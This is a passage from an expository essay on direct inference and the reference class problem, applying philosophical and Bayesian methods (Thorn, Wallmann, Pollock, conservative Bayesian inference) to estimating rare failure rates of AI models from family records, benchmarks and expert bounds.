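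This pattern alone doesn't refute Thorn. Any distribution of belief that peaks near 0.25 and falls off on both sides will eventually produce it, even a much wider one. With a bell curve centred on 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the estimate still falls from about 0.28 to 0.26 when the higher rate goes from 0.4 to 0.5. If 0.6 is far less plausible than 0.2, then once we learn that the rate is one of the two, our estimate should be close to 0.2. The dispute is over how quickly plausibility should fall with distance from the broad class's rate.

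Wallmann's examples with larger classes count more heavily against Thorn's method. Suppose the broad class has 1,000 members and a rate of 0.25, and the specific class has 100 members and a rate between 0.2 and 0.4. Thorn's method gives 0.257, and raising the upper limit from 0.4 to any higher value, even 1, doesn't change that answer. The method is then effectively the precision rule, because the information about the specific class makes almost no difference. If the specific class's only possible rates are 0.3 and 0.4, the answer is 0.300.

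The new model in example A is another large class. Suppose its family makes 1,000,000 runs with 200 failures, and the new model makes 100,000 of those runs. About 95% of all sets of 100,000 runs drawn from that million contain between 12 and 28 failures, a rate of 0.012% to 0.028%. A model that fails in 0.1% of runs would account for 100 of the 200 failures, and almost no set of 100,000 runs contains that many.

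Thorn's method has no step for test samples, so the evaluator would have to enter the new model's 95% interval as if it were a list of possible rates. After two failures in 2,000 runs, the method gives 0.02%, the family's rate. After three, it gives about 0.032%, just above the bottom of the interval. This avoids the jump that Kyburg's rules produce at the third failure, but only by giving the test hardly any weight. Three failures in 2,000 runs are nearly ten times as probable at the observed rate of 0.15% as at 0.032%.

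Thorn thinks earlier accounts go wrong on Stone's urn. But if the Taiwan Division orders more than about 600 balls out of a much larger total, counting subsets also leads to guessing red, which Stone rejects.

### The classes people study are unusual subsets

The cause is the small spread among arbitrary subsets. If a broad class of N members has the rate r, the variance of the rate among its subsets of size k is

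r(1 − r)/k × (N − k)/(N − 1)

The standard deviation is 13 percentage points for ten soldiers out of 100 and 4 points for 100 members out of 1,000, and it keeps shrinking as k grows. Giving every subset equal weight means assuming that the specific class is a random sample of the broad class.

Wallmann notes that rates vary far more across real subclasses than across arbitrary ones. Smoking rates in the United States differ strongly by sex, age, education and poverty, which would be almost impossible if people were grouped arbitrarily. People study age or education because they suspect that it affects smoking, and they are often right.

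The command unit belongs to the set of all ten-member subsets, but also to the narrower set of subclasses that people actually use in such inferences. Thorn prefers specificity, so by his own standard the spread in the narrower set should determine the weights. Wallmann proposes using that spread as a prior.

In Thorn's example, the uncertainty about the command unit comes from not knowing whether Company B is artillery or infantry. The obvious evidence would be the number of companies of each kind, which counting sets of ten soldiers doesn't provide. Armies also don't pick command units at random. The method would be appropriate for a unit actually drawn at random, or for a random sample of one model's runs. But a new model differs from its relatives in training or design, and those differences may affect how often it fails.

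Wallmann finds a second fault, which is that Thorn's weights come from the broad class alone. If the possible rates for the specific class are 0.5 and 0.7, some evidence must have ruled out the others, and that evidence will often favour one of the two. But with a company rate of 0.25, the weights give an estimate of 0.507, however strongly the evidence about the unit supports 0.7.

Thorn allows for part of this criticism. He calls his inferences defeasible, meaning that better information can override them, and he admits he hasn't shown that no rival method exists. He could accept a better set of subclasses and still use expected rates, but he would have to give up the equal weighting of all subsets that produced the numbers.

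Wallmann thanks Thorn for comments on earlier versions of his article, but Thorn does not appear to have published a reply. In *Direct Inference from Imprecise Frequencies*, Thorn proposes that even minimal information about a narrower class defeats an inference from the broader one, so long as the narrower class isn't gerrymandered. This clearly breaks with Kyburg's precision rule. In large classes, though, the subset count would give nearly the same number as the defeated inference.

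### Two overlapping classes with no data on the overlap

Reichenbach thought we should draw no conclusion when a case belongs to two overlapping classes and we have no figures for their intersection. Thorn (2019), in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, argues that we often can. In his example, Robert lives in a south-facing apartment on the third floor. In his building, 60% of the residents of south-facing apartments own a car, and 40% of the third-floor residents do.

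Thorn forms every pair that consists of one resident from a south-facing apartment and one from the third floor. He then keeps only the pairs in which both own a car or neither does. Robert paired with himself is one of these pairs, since he cannot both own a car and not own one. If the two rates are a and b, the share of the remaining pairs in which both own a car is

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

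Thorn's method combines rates of 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.5, while Kyburg and Teng would give the range from 0.4 to 0.6. For rates of 0.6 and 0.7, Thorn gets 0.78, which is outside Kyburg and Teng's range of 0.6 to 0.7. He thinks this is right, because two separate signs that someone owns a car should together be stronger evidence than either one alone.

*From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* derives the same formula for classes that have only one member in common. If 20% of Republicans and 20% of bankers are pacifists, the formula gives a random-worlds probability of about 6% that a Republican banker is a pacifist.

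A referee objected that the construction is arbitrary. If the two classes have rates of 0.75 and 0.25, pairs give 0.5, but triples with one member from the first class and two from the second give 0.25 and form a more specific class in Thorn's sense. Thorn answers that a still more specific class of triples restores 0.5, and that a limit on the length of these lists stops the sequence there. He admits that he has no direct and compelling argument for such a limit. If classes can be made more specific by adding copies of the same person, specificity is a weak reason to trust the result.

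The formula can also underestimate rare failures. Suppose a new model fails in 1% of runs in another product, and an older model fails in 1% of runs in the product the evaluator cares about. For the new model in that product, the formula gives a failure rate of about 0.01%, a hundred times lower than either observed rate. This happens because the formula treats 50% as the neutral rate, so each 1% rate counts as strong evidence against failure. But if comparable models in comparable products fail in only 0.1% of runs, both observed rates are ten times higher than usual and should raise the estimate.

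Pollock's version includes this general rate. In terms of odds, meaning the probability of failure divided by the probability of no failure, it is

odds for the overlap = (odds in class 1 × odds in class 2) / odds in general

With two records of 1%, the result is about 9% if the general rate is 0.1%, 1% if the general rate is 1%, and 0.01%, which is Thorn's figure, if the general rate is 50%.

Thorn criticizes Pollock for taking the general rate among all objects, which is close to zero for most properties. If 1% of objects have a property and each of two classes has a rate of 50%, Pollock's formula gives 99% for their overlap. An evaluator could avoid much of this problem by using the rate among comparable runs. Thorn also argues that Pollock is implausibly confident in being almost certain of the exact rate in the overlap. Wallmann makes much the same complaint about Thorn's own subset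 counts.

Thorn makes no claim about the true rate in the overlap and grants that it may differ dramatically from his answer. Pollock's formula is exact if membership in one class is independent of membership in the other, both among failures and among successes. A weakness that appears only when the new model runs in the new product would violate that condition and would not show up in either record.

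## Weigh both estimates by sample size and by how much classes differ

Wallmann replaces Thorn's subset counts with the rates in the subclasses that people actually choose for direct inference. He calls the distribution of these rates the natural distribution and uses it as a prior for the specific class's unknown rate. He then updates the prior with a sample from the specific class, using Bayes' theorem, and takes the average of the updated distribution as the probability for the single case.

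Unlike Kyburg and Teng's rules, the update favours the values that fit the sample best. In Wallmann's example, 8 of 16 sampled members of the specific class have the property. This result is about 3,500 times as probable if the true rate is 0.5 as it is if the true rate is 0.1.

### The pooling formula

Wallmann doesn't commit himself to a shape for the prior. A common choice is the Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1, because it makes the update simple. Its density at the rate p is proportional to

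p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

where a and b determine its centre and width. If the specific class has k failures in n runs, the probability of that result is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). Multiplying the two expressions gives another Beta distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + n − k in place of b. The mean of a Beta distribution is a/(a + b), so the updated mean is (a + k)/(a + b + n). Let μ be the prior mean, which is the broad class's rate, and let m be a + b. Then a = mμ, and the estimate is

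(mμ + k) / (m + n)

The prior has the same effect as adding m runs of the specific class with mμ failures. The formula is a weighted average of the broad rate μ, with weight m/(m + n), and the observed rate k/n, with weight n/(m + n).

The between-class spread determines m. The variance of a Beta distribution is μ(1 − μ)/(m + 1), so if the true rates of the subclasses have a standard deviation of s, then

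m = μ(1 − μ)/s² − 1

Doubling the spread cuts m to about a quarter. The number of runs in the broad class doesn't appear in this equation. A million runs of a model family can be worth 500,000 runs of the new model or only 50, depending on how much the family's members differ.

In Roland's case, suppose 27.3% of male Austrians smoke, and 8 of 16 sampled 32-year-olds do. If smoking rates in groups like his have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, m is about 19 and the estimate is 38%. If the standard deviation is only 5 points, m is about 78 and the estimate is 31%. If it is 10 points but the sample has 80 smokers out of 160, the estimate is 48%.

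Wallmann also proposes the principle that data about the specific class should get more weight than expectations derived from the broad class. The formula satisfies this only when n is larger than m. But he says the broad class should influence the answer when the sample is small, and in the formula it does.

In example A, μ is 0.02% and n is 2,000. The spread is about ten times the mean when m is 50, equal to the mean when m is 5,000, and a tenth of the mean when m is 500,000.

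| Failures in 2,000 runs | Estimate, m = 500,000 | Estimate, m = 5,000 | Estimate, m = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020% | 0.014% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 0.020% | 0.043% | 0.098% |
| 3 | 0.021% | 0.057% | 0.147% |
| 10 | 0.022% | 0.157% | 0.488% |

In the middle column, each additional failure raises the estimate by the same 0.014 percentage points, so the third failure causes no jump. With m = 500,000, the evaluator almost always reports the family's rate, as under Kyburg and Teng's precision rule. With m = 50, the new model's own results determine the estimate, as under their specificity rule.

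Thorn's subset counts are close to the first extreme. If the new model makes 100,000 of the family's 1,000,000 runs, the spread among arbitrary subsets corresponds to an m of about 111,000. Even ten failures in 2,000 runs would then raise the estimate only to 0.028%. As Wallmann remarks, data can hardly update a prior with so little spread.

The top right figure, 0.0005%, follows from the prior, though it looks far too low given that 2,000 clean runs exclude only rates above about 0.15%. If the average rate is 0.02% and the spread is ten times as large, nearly all models must have rates close to zero and a few must fail often. A clean record then suggests that the new model is one of the many safe ones. An evaluator who chose a small m to be cautious about the family's record may not intend this effect.

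The formula also underestimates the failure rates of the worst models. With m = 5,000, a model that fails in 0.1% of runs has two failures on average, and its average estimate is 0.043%, less than half the true rate. For a decision about one release, the whole updated distribution is more useful than its mean. Before the test, this prior gives a 0.7% chance that the new model's failure rate exceeds 0.1%. That chance rises to 3% after two failures and 8% after three.

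### Estimating the spread

Wallmann leaves open how to find the natural distribution, but mentions two approaches. Researchers could sample past direct inferences and record how the rates in the subclasses compare with those in the broad classes. Or they could assume that the distribution has some reasonable properties, for example that the expected rate in a subclass equals the broad class's rate. That assumption determines μ but not m, which is what the dispute is about.

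A hierarchical model treats the true rates of many classes as draws from one common distribution, and uses the results from all the classes to estimate that distribution's mean and spread. In the simplest version, we subtract the variance that chance alone would produce from the variance of the observed rates. The square root of the remainder is the between-class spread.

Suppose again that example A's family consists of ten models with 100,000 runs each. If each model failed 20 times, there is no sign of spread between models, m is very large, and the estimate for a new model with two failures in 2,000 runs stays close to 0.02%. If one model had all 200 failures, the estimated spread is about 0.063 percentage points, m is about 500, and the estimate for the same new model is 0.084%.

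Even 0.084% may be too low when one model accounts for all the failures. If every model either never fails or fails in 0.2% of runs, a single failure proves that the new model is the second kind, so the estimate should be 0.2%. The Beta distribution can't represent two separate groups, but Wallmann's general method can because it accepts a prior of any shape.

### Nuclear plants and clinical trials

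Risk analysts for nuclear power plants have the same problem when a pump at one plant has few recorded failures or none. In 1983, Stanley Kaplan described a two-stage Bayesian procedure for such cases. The first stage uses records from many plants to estimate how failure rates vary between plants. The second stage uses that distribution as the prior for one plant and updates it with that plant's own record. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook on parameter estimation, NUREG/CR-6823, includes hierarchical models for this purpose.

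Medical researchers sometimes reuse control groups from earlier trials so that fewer new patients go without the treatment. The old results can mislead if the patients or their care have changed. In 2014, Schmidli and colleagues proposed a robust prior, which mixes a prior based on the earlier trials with a vague one. Bayes' theorem shifts weight to whichever part predicted the new data better, so the old data count for less when the two disagree.

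In example A, we can give 90% of the weight to the prior with m = 5,000 and 10% to a vague prior with a mean of 1% and m = 100. After three failures, the vague prior's weight rises to 21% and the estimate is 0.086%, compared with 0.057% without the vague prior. After ten failures, the vague prior has nearly all the weight and the estimate is 0.52%, compared with 0.157% without it.

This protection works only if the new model fails during the test. A model that fails in 0.1% of runs has a 14% chance of completing 2,000 runs without a failure. If it does, the robust prior gives 0.015%, close to the 0.014% in the table.

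A forecaster who starts with a base rate and adjusts it for the details of a case does the same calculation informally. The more cases of direct evidence the forecaster would need to move halfway from the base rate to the rate in those cases, the larger the implied m.

### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

*Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes scoring language models with a Dirichlet prior, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. On simulated data and mathematics benchmarks, this method reached stable model rankings with fewer samples than pass@k, a common measure of whether a model succeeds at least once in k attempts. The method also allows evaluators to reuse earlier evidence "when justified", but the formula cannot determine when reuse is justified.

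*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework from the UK AI Security Institute that fits hierarchical models to evaluation results. The results come in layers, because an AI model answers each question several times, the questions belong to tasks, and the tasks belong to broader domains. A hierarchical model can estimate separately how much results vary at each layer.

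*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* builds on the framework's software to compare methods. It found that methods that ignore the layers give biased estimates and may suggest differences between models that aren't real. On a benchmark of agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps), the hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount and kind of data than those of the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of related results. Stability alone is weak evidence of accuracy, because a strong prior also makes estimates stable. The paper also found that hierarchical models were less biased on question-answering benchmarks, which is better evidence that they are accurate.

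*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) uses a hierarchical model to decide when an evaluation has collected enough data. The model partially pools the questions in a task, which moves each question's estimate toward the task's average, and moves it further when the question has fewer answers. It pools only partially because full pooling would ignore that some questions are easier than others, while estimating each question separately would discard what they have in common.

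The program, called optstop, calculates a 97% credible interval, a range that contains the true value with 97% probability if the model and its prior are right. It stops testing a question or a whole task when the relevant interval is narrower than a chosen limit. It can also stop earlier if the interval has almost stopped shrinking.

Pilditch tested the program in nine settings, which combined three types of score with three levels of performance. Each setting had about 200 questions with ten attempts at each, and the limit was 5 percentage points. The evaluation always ran to the end while the program recorded where it would have stopped, so any difference in the scores came from stopping early. Early stopping would have saved 57% to 97% of the attempts, with an average of 81%. The scores changed by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by at most 0.022.

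These savings are large and have little downside for ordinary benchmarks, but the test provides little evidence about rare harm. On a dangerous task, the harmful event is a rare success by the model, and the lowest success rate in the nine settings was about 5%. For rates below 1%, the program multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit. None of the nine settings activated this safeguard, although Pilditch examined it in a separate analysis.

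With the default settings, the safeguard lowers the limit to 1 percentage point, which is still 50 times the family's rate in example A. For a single rate with a flat prior, about 350 clean runs make the interval that narrow, but a model that causes harm in 0.1% of runs has a 70% chance of producing that many clean runs in a row. The program's model for pass-or-fail scores also keeps each question's success rate between 0.25% and 99.75% for numerical stability, so it can't represent a rate of 0.02%.

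In simulations with moderate differences between questions, the model's 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Pilditch points out that the program guarantees an interval's width but not how often it contains the true value. For rare harms, as Pilditch also suggests, the best use of the program may be to run fewer attempts on ordinary tasks and use the saved attempts on dangerous ones.

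Another problem is that similar prompts make the n in the pooling formula too large. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, grouped prompts with similar meanings and assumed that all prompts in a group had the same success rate. They tested this on four sets of attack prompts and two small language models. Treating every prompt as independent could overstate the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6, and their correction reduced prediction errors by 4% to 73%.

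If the factor in example A were 5.6, the 2,000 runs would count as about 357 independent runs. With m = 5,000, the estimate after three failures would fall from 0.057% to 0.029%, and the estimate after a clean record would rise from 0.014% to 0.019%. Counting similar runs as independent therefore moves the estimate for the new model too far in response to both good and bad results.

Llewellyn and colleagues also give every group of prompts the same weight in the final score, however many prompts it contains, so the score estimates the average over groups rather than the average over prompts. If users try one kind of attack much more often than the others, neither average will match the rate in actual use.

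### Too few models

A benchmark can contain hundreds of questions, so evaluators can estimate the spread between questions fairly well. Example A requires an estimate of the spread between models, which is harder because a family may have only five or ten models. Running each model more times doesn't solve this problem.

If the rates of five models come from a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true spread extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed spread. The bell curve is a generous assumption, because the rates of rare failures are usually more skewed. Since m depends on the square of the spread, its upper limit is about 23 times its lower limit. If the best estimate of m is 5,000, the interval is roughly 600 to 14,000, and the new model's estimate after three failures could range from 0.036% to 0.12%. With ten models, the limits for m still differ by a factor of seven.

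The family's interval of 0.017% to 0.023% describes the runs of these ten models well, but it is too narrow for the average rate among models of this kind. If the ten models' rates have a standard deviation of 0.02 percentage points, the standard error of their average is about 0.006 points, more than four times the sampling error from a million runs.

A fully Bayesian analysis also puts a prior on the spread, as Pilditch's model does. This accounts for the uncertainty, but with only five models, that prior will strongly affect the answer. An evaluator can at least show how the estimate changes over the plausible range of m.

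Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, show how much an estimate for a new model can depend on results from a few older ones. They gave six OpenAI models 50 questions, ten times each. The models' success rates ranged from 14% to 82%. They used these results to calculate where a new model ranked among the six. With all 50 questions, the rankings were clear. With 20 questions, the most likely position for each of four further models still had a probability of at least 65%. With ten or fewer, DeepSeek-R1's most likely position had a probability below 50%.

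When a model ranks between two older ones, the method assumes that its probability of answering a question correctly is the average of theirs. But models can have different strengths. Xiao and colleagues ranked DeepSeek-R1 just below OpenAI's o1 and found that o1's advantage was mainly in subjects that require a lot of knowledge. Predicting a particular dangerous ability from such a ranking requires knowing how often new models depart from the expected pattern, and six models provide little evidence about that.

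### Is the new model like the old ones?

Even a well-estimated spread helps only if the new model is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that before seeing the results we have no reason to expect a higher or lower rate from it than from any of the others. We usually do have a reason, because developers build new models to do more than their predecessors.

Suppose four generations of a family have an average rate of 0.02%, and the rate doubled with each generation. The latest model has a rate of about 0.043%, and if the trend continues, the next will have about 0.085%, so a prior centred on the average would be more than four times too low for it. A hierarchical model can include the trend and pool only the differences from it, but the evaluator must then extrapolate from four points. The next model might also gain an ability none of the others had.

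Pilditch's method also depends on exchangeability, in this case among the results within a task. When some questions are systematically harder than others, Pilditch recommends dividing them into smaller, more uniform groups, but reaching the same precision in each group then takes more data. This tradeoff is the reference class problem again, and the hierarchical model still requires choosing the groups.

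Exchangeability is easier to defend for power plants, because many plants use similar pumps for similar work. An evaluator could make a similar argument for a small update to an existing model. That argument is harder to make for a model with a new training method or much greater abilities, and evaluators need the estimate most for those models.

### Admissibility

One philosophical objection is that direct inference may not fit into Bayesian reasoning. *Admissibility Troubles for Bayesian Direct Inference Principles* (Wallmann and Hawthorne, 2018) examines the rule that a known chance should determine our degree of belief as long as our other evidence is admissible. Evidence is inadmissible if, for example, it gives direct information about the outcome. The paper shows that some apparently harmless statements are also inadmissible.

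In their example, Maria knows that two fair dice have a 1/6 chance of adding up to seven. John tells her that he will buy her dinner if and only if the next throw is a seven. If d is her earlier probability that John would buy dinner, and she thought this had nothing to do with the dice, then adding his statement to her evidence changes the probability of a seven to

d / (5 − 4d)

The result is about 2% if d is 0.1 and about 64% if d is 0.9. It stays at 1/6 only if d is 0.5. Yet John's offer doesn't seem to give Maria a reason to change her bets on the dice.

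In *The ubiquitous defeaters* (2019), Gyenis and Wronski argued that a formal system designed for probabilities of probabilities would solve the problem. In *Admissibility and Bayesian direct inference* (2020), they show that the problem remains in that system.

A fairly natural reply is that Maria learns not only that dinner and a seven go together, but also that John has made an offer, which he was no more likely to make if the next throw was going to be a seven. Once she takes the offer into account, she is as confident of dinner after a seven as she is of no dinner after any other result. The probability of a seven then stays at 1/6, by Wallmann and Hawthorne's own theorem. This removes much of the example's oddity, but it also means a Bayesian has to model how each piece of evidence arose.

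The second problem is closer to an evaluator's work. Suppose an evaluator accepts that a family fails in 0.02% of runs and one of its models in 0.15%, and doesn't know for certain which model will make the next run. Let q be the probability that it will be this model, and x the failure probability if it isn't. If the evaluator uses the family's rate for the next run, the probability calculus imposes a constraint like the one in Williamson's tuberculosis example:

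0.02% = 0.15% × q + x × (1 − q)

Since x can't be negative, q can't be more than about 13%, but the evaluator may have good evidence that q is 90%. One reply, which Wallmann and Hawthorne discuss, is to give up the broad rate whenever the accepted hypothesis includes a rate for a more specific class. Hawthorne finds this acceptable. Wallmann finds it implausible that the specific rate should displace the broad one when nobody has established that the case belongs to the specific class. A year after publishing his own Bayesian solution, he concludes that the Bayesian account of direct inference fails.

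The pooling formula avoids this contradiction because it uses the family's rate only as the mean of a prior for the new model's rate, not as the probability for the new model. If the evaluator doesn't know which model will make the next run, they can average the models' estimates, weighted by how likely each model is to make it. The objection is more serious for Wallmann's justification of the prior. He uses the variation in rates among the subclasses people use to infer a probability for the rate of this particular subclass, which is itself a direct inference. An evaluator can instead defend the prior as a modelling assumption and test it on earlier models by checking how well it would have predicted each model's rate from the others.

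Such a check isn't possible in example B. The evaluator has 30,000 clean attempts on uses that the benchmark covers and wants to use them to lower the estimate for the other 40%. How much weight those attempts should get depends on how much failure rates differ between kinds of use. The evaluator has results for only one kind, so they can't estimate that difference, and any value of m would be a guess.

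## Report an upper bound instead of a blended estimate

Proponents of the fourth position avoid guessing m by reporting the highest failure rate consistent with the evidence. If that rate is too high, they look for more evidence or limit the release.

The usual argument for reporting an upper bound is that underestimating the rate of a serious harm is much worse than overestimating it. A Bayesian can reply that how bad each error would be should affect the decision, not the probability estimate. Multiplying the best estimate of the failure rate by the harm from a failure gives a terrible outcome heavy weight even if it is improbable.

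That reply works when there is a best estimate to multiply. In example B, the experts say only that the failure rate outside the benchmark is at most 2%. That bound is compatible with an average guess of 0.1%, 1% or nearly 2%. An evaluator who picks one adds information the experts didn't supply.

### The bound for partial coverage

Let w be the share of uses that the benchmark covers, p₁ the failure rate for those uses and p₂ the failure rate for all others. A use drawn at random is of the covered kind with probability w, so the overall failure rate is

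p = w × p₁ + (1 − w) × p₂

If p₁ is at most u₁ and p₂ is at most u₂, then

p ≤ w × u₁ + (1 − w) × u₂

In example B, this gives 0.6 × 0.01% + 0.4 × 2% = 0.006% + 0.8% = 0.806%. Almost all of it comes from the untested uses.

| Change to example B | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.806% |
| Ten times as many clean benchmark attempts | 0.8006% |
| Expert ceiling of 1% instead of 2% | 0.406% |
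| Benchmark covers 50% of uses instead of 60% | 1.005% |
| No expert ceiling | 40.006% |
| Developer allows only the covered uses | 0.01% |

Another 270,000 clean attempts would lower the bound by less than 1%, while evidence that halves the experts' ceiling would halve the bound. The bound also depends on the share w, which has to come from the operational profile because benchmark results contain no information about it.

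The benchmark's bound has 95% confidence. If the experts' ceiling is correct, the sum can be too low only when the benchmark's bound is, so the sum also has at least 95% confidence. If ceilings of this kind are wrong 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of the two bounds is wrong is at most 5% + 10% = 15%, so the sum has at least 85% confidence. This holds whether or not the two errors are related.

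Raising the confidence level for the benchmark part to 99.9% increases its bound from 0.01% to 0.023% and the sum only to 0.814%. Doubt about the experts is harder to reduce. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, note that people judge probabilities well mainly when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Experts on rare AI harms get little such feedback, so an evaluator should state the ceiling as an assumption.

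### Williamson's cautious rule

A decision-maker may still want a single number. Williamson's cautious rule, as Wallmann describes it, is to take the value closest to one half in the interval that the reasoner accepts. For a rare event, that value is the upper end of the interval.

Squared error shows how this limits the worst-case expected loss. If the true rate is p and the reasoner states v, the expected penalty is

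p(1 − v)² + (1 − p)v²

When v is below one half, this penalty grows with p, so it is largest when p is at the top of the interval. The reasoner minimises this worst-case penalty by stating the top value.

In example A, the new model's interval after three failures is 0.031% to 0.44%, so the rule gives the upper end, 0.44%. Raising the confidence level to 99.9% raises that answer to about 0.7%. Under Kyburg and Teng's precision rule, the same change lowered the answer to the family's rate.

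But the rule doesn't determine which interval to use. After two failures, it gives 0.36% if the evaluator starts from the new model's interval and 0.023% if the evaluator starts from the family's. It also guards against error in either direction, not against missed danger in particular. If a harmful event has a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, the rule selects 0.6, the least alarming value, because it is closest to one half. An evaluator who cares most about missing a danger should use the upper end whether or not it is closest to one half. For rare events the two policies agree, because the upper end is also the value closest to one half.

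### The worst prior that fits

Reliability engineers developed conservative Bayesian inference, which uses prior beliefs without inventing a complete prior. The assessor states a few beliefs they can defend, considers every prior compatible with them, and reports the worst result any of those priors gives.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start with an expert who can state only one belief, that a system's failure rate is below y, and who has a doubt x about it. The worst distribution puts the probability 1 − x at the rate y and the remaining x at a rate of 1. The chance that the system fails the next time someone uses it is then at most

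(1 − x) × y + x = x + y − xy

Suppose the experts in example B are 90% sure of their 2% ceiling and have no view about what happens if they are wrong. The worst-case chance of failure is then 0.1 + 0.02 − 0.002 = 11.8% for an untested use and about 4.7% for a use drawn at random. The 4.7% is a chance of failure that includes the possibility that the experts are wrong, while the 0.806% is a rate that holds only if they are right.

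Bishop and colleagues examined an argument they had met in practice, in which an engineer who is 99% sure that a failure rate is below one in 100,000 claims only one in 1,000 to be safe, and treats that weaker claim as certain. The formula doesn't support this, because the 1% doubt alone makes the worst-case chance of failure about one in 100. The engineer can justify one in 1,000 only if the doubt is below one in 1,000, however strong the original claim. Bishop and colleagues call this conservatism "very unforgiving" until the assessor adds a long record of failure-free operation.

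A record of tests without failures changes which prior is worst. A system that always fails would fail its first test, so one passed test rules it out. The dangerous possibility is now a failure rate low enough to go undetected in testing but high enough to matter later.

Strigini and Povyakalo study an assessor who gives a probability θ to a failure rate of exactly zero and says nothing about the other possible rates. They prove that the worst prior puts all of the remaining probability, 1 − θ, at a single rate q. After n clean runs, the chance of failure on the next run is

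(1 − θ) × q × (1 − q)^n / (θ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q)^n)

With θ = 0.9 and 2,000 clean runs, the chance of failure on the next run is highest when q ≈ 0.05%, where it is about 0.002%. If q is much larger, say 10%, the test would almost certainly have revealed it, so the chance is practically zero. If q is one in a million, the clean runs are little evidence against it, but the chance is still only about one in ten million. With θ = 0.5, the highest chance is about 0.014%, at q ≈ 0.064%.

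For other cases, let t = nq. When n is large, the worst-case chance is (t − 1)/n, where t is the solution of

t − 1 = ((1 − θ)/θ) × e^(−t)

These bounds are low mostly because of θ, the prior probability that the failure rate is exactly zero. A flat prior gives that possibility no probability, and its expected failure rate after 2,000 clean runs was 0.05%, more than three times the worst case for θ = 0.5. With θ = 0.01, the worst case rises to about 0.13%, close to the 0.15% from the rule of three. With θ = 0, no bound below 100% is possible.

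For an AI model, θ could be the probability that it lacks the dangerous capability altogether. The evaluator then doesn't have to assume how often a model with the capability would succeed, because the conservative method uses whichever assumption gives the most pessimistic answer.

Evidence for θ is hard to find. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, uses the operating experience of earlier, similar systems. But Strigini and Povyakalo point out that nobody knows that those systems were free of faults, only that they ran for a long time without failing. They suggest replacing a failure rate of zero with one very close to zero. This seems more realistic for language models too, since a model that generates words partly at random may give almost any output a tiny probability.

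### One run or a million

The chance of failure on the next run is a poor guide to what happens after release to many users. Strigini and Povyakalo's method also covers a longer period. In their example, a fleet of cars has used a safety-critical system for a year without failure. If θ was 0.5, the worst-case probability of a second year without failure is above 80%.

If a model passes a developer's 2,000 test runs and users then make another 2,000, the worst-case chance of at least one failure is 2.6% for θ = 0.9 and 17% for θ = 0.5. If users make a million runs, the chances rise to 9.9% and 49.6%. These are nearly the 10% and 50% doubt that the evaluator had before the test, because a failure rate can be low enough to pass 2,000 runs and still produce a failure in a million.

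The worst prior differs for each of these periods, so an evaluator must repeat the calculation for each question. Strigini and Povyakalo warn against finding the worst prior for one question and using it to calculate other quantities. A prior that looks pessimistic can give optimistic results. For example, if a prior places all the doubt at a very high failure rate, a few runs without a failure remove nearly all of that doubt.

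Both calculations also assume that runs are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends the conservative approach to cases where assessors doubt this assumption.

### Replacing a trusted predecessor

A new system often replaces an old one with a good record. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) examines how far that record is evidence that the new system is reliable. Regulators already use arguments that compare a new system with an old one. In the United States, the maker of a new medical device can get simplified approval by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one on the market, and French law requires that changes to a railway leave it at least as safe overall as before.

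Suppose the old system's failure rate is known to be a, and the assessor has confidence c that the new system is no worse. If the new system is worse, it might fail every time, so before any tests the expected failure rate of the new system is at most

c × a + (1 − c)

Even an assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one can conclude only that its rate is at most a, the old system's rate. Any doubt makes the bound much higher, but testing the new system quickly reduces it. The table below uses example A's family rate of 0.02% as the old system's rate and includes the earlier cases for comparison.

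| Belief before the test | Worst-case chance of failure before the test | After 2,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% sure that the rate is zero | 10% | 0.002% |
| 50% sure that the rate is zero | 50% | 0.014% |
| 90% sure that the rate is at most 0.02% | 10% | 0.022% |
| 50% sure that the rate is at most 0.02% | 50% | 0.034% |

The third and fourth rows are useful for example A because the evaluator needs only one belief about how the new model compares with its family, not an estimate of the between-class spread. But confidence that a new model is "no worse" is easier to justify for a protection system that does the same job as its predecessor than for an AI model that developers have made more capable. For dangerous capabilities, evaluators often have good reason to expect the new model to be worse.

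Littlewood and colleagues also found that it is unsafe to use our uncertain beliefs about the old system's failure rate as the prior for the new system, even when we are certain that the new system is at least as reliable. This prior seems cautious, but it gives results that are too optimistic after tests with no failures.

A simple case shows why. Suppose the old system's failure rate is either zero or 10%, with equal probability. If we use this as the prior for the new system, 2,000 clean runs practically rule out the 10% and the expected failure rate falls to almost nothing. But the new system might be an improvement that would cut a 10% failure rate to 0.064%. Failures that rare are easy to miss, and a system with that rate passes all 2,000 runs more than a quarter of the time. After 2,000 clean runs, the chance of failure on the next run is then 0.014%, allowing for the possibility that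 the rate is zero.

### What testing alone cannot show

Some safety requirements are too strict for any feasible test to confirm. Aviation regulators often set the limit for catastrophic failures at about one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this limit with 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one test system or 342 years for a thousand running in parallel.

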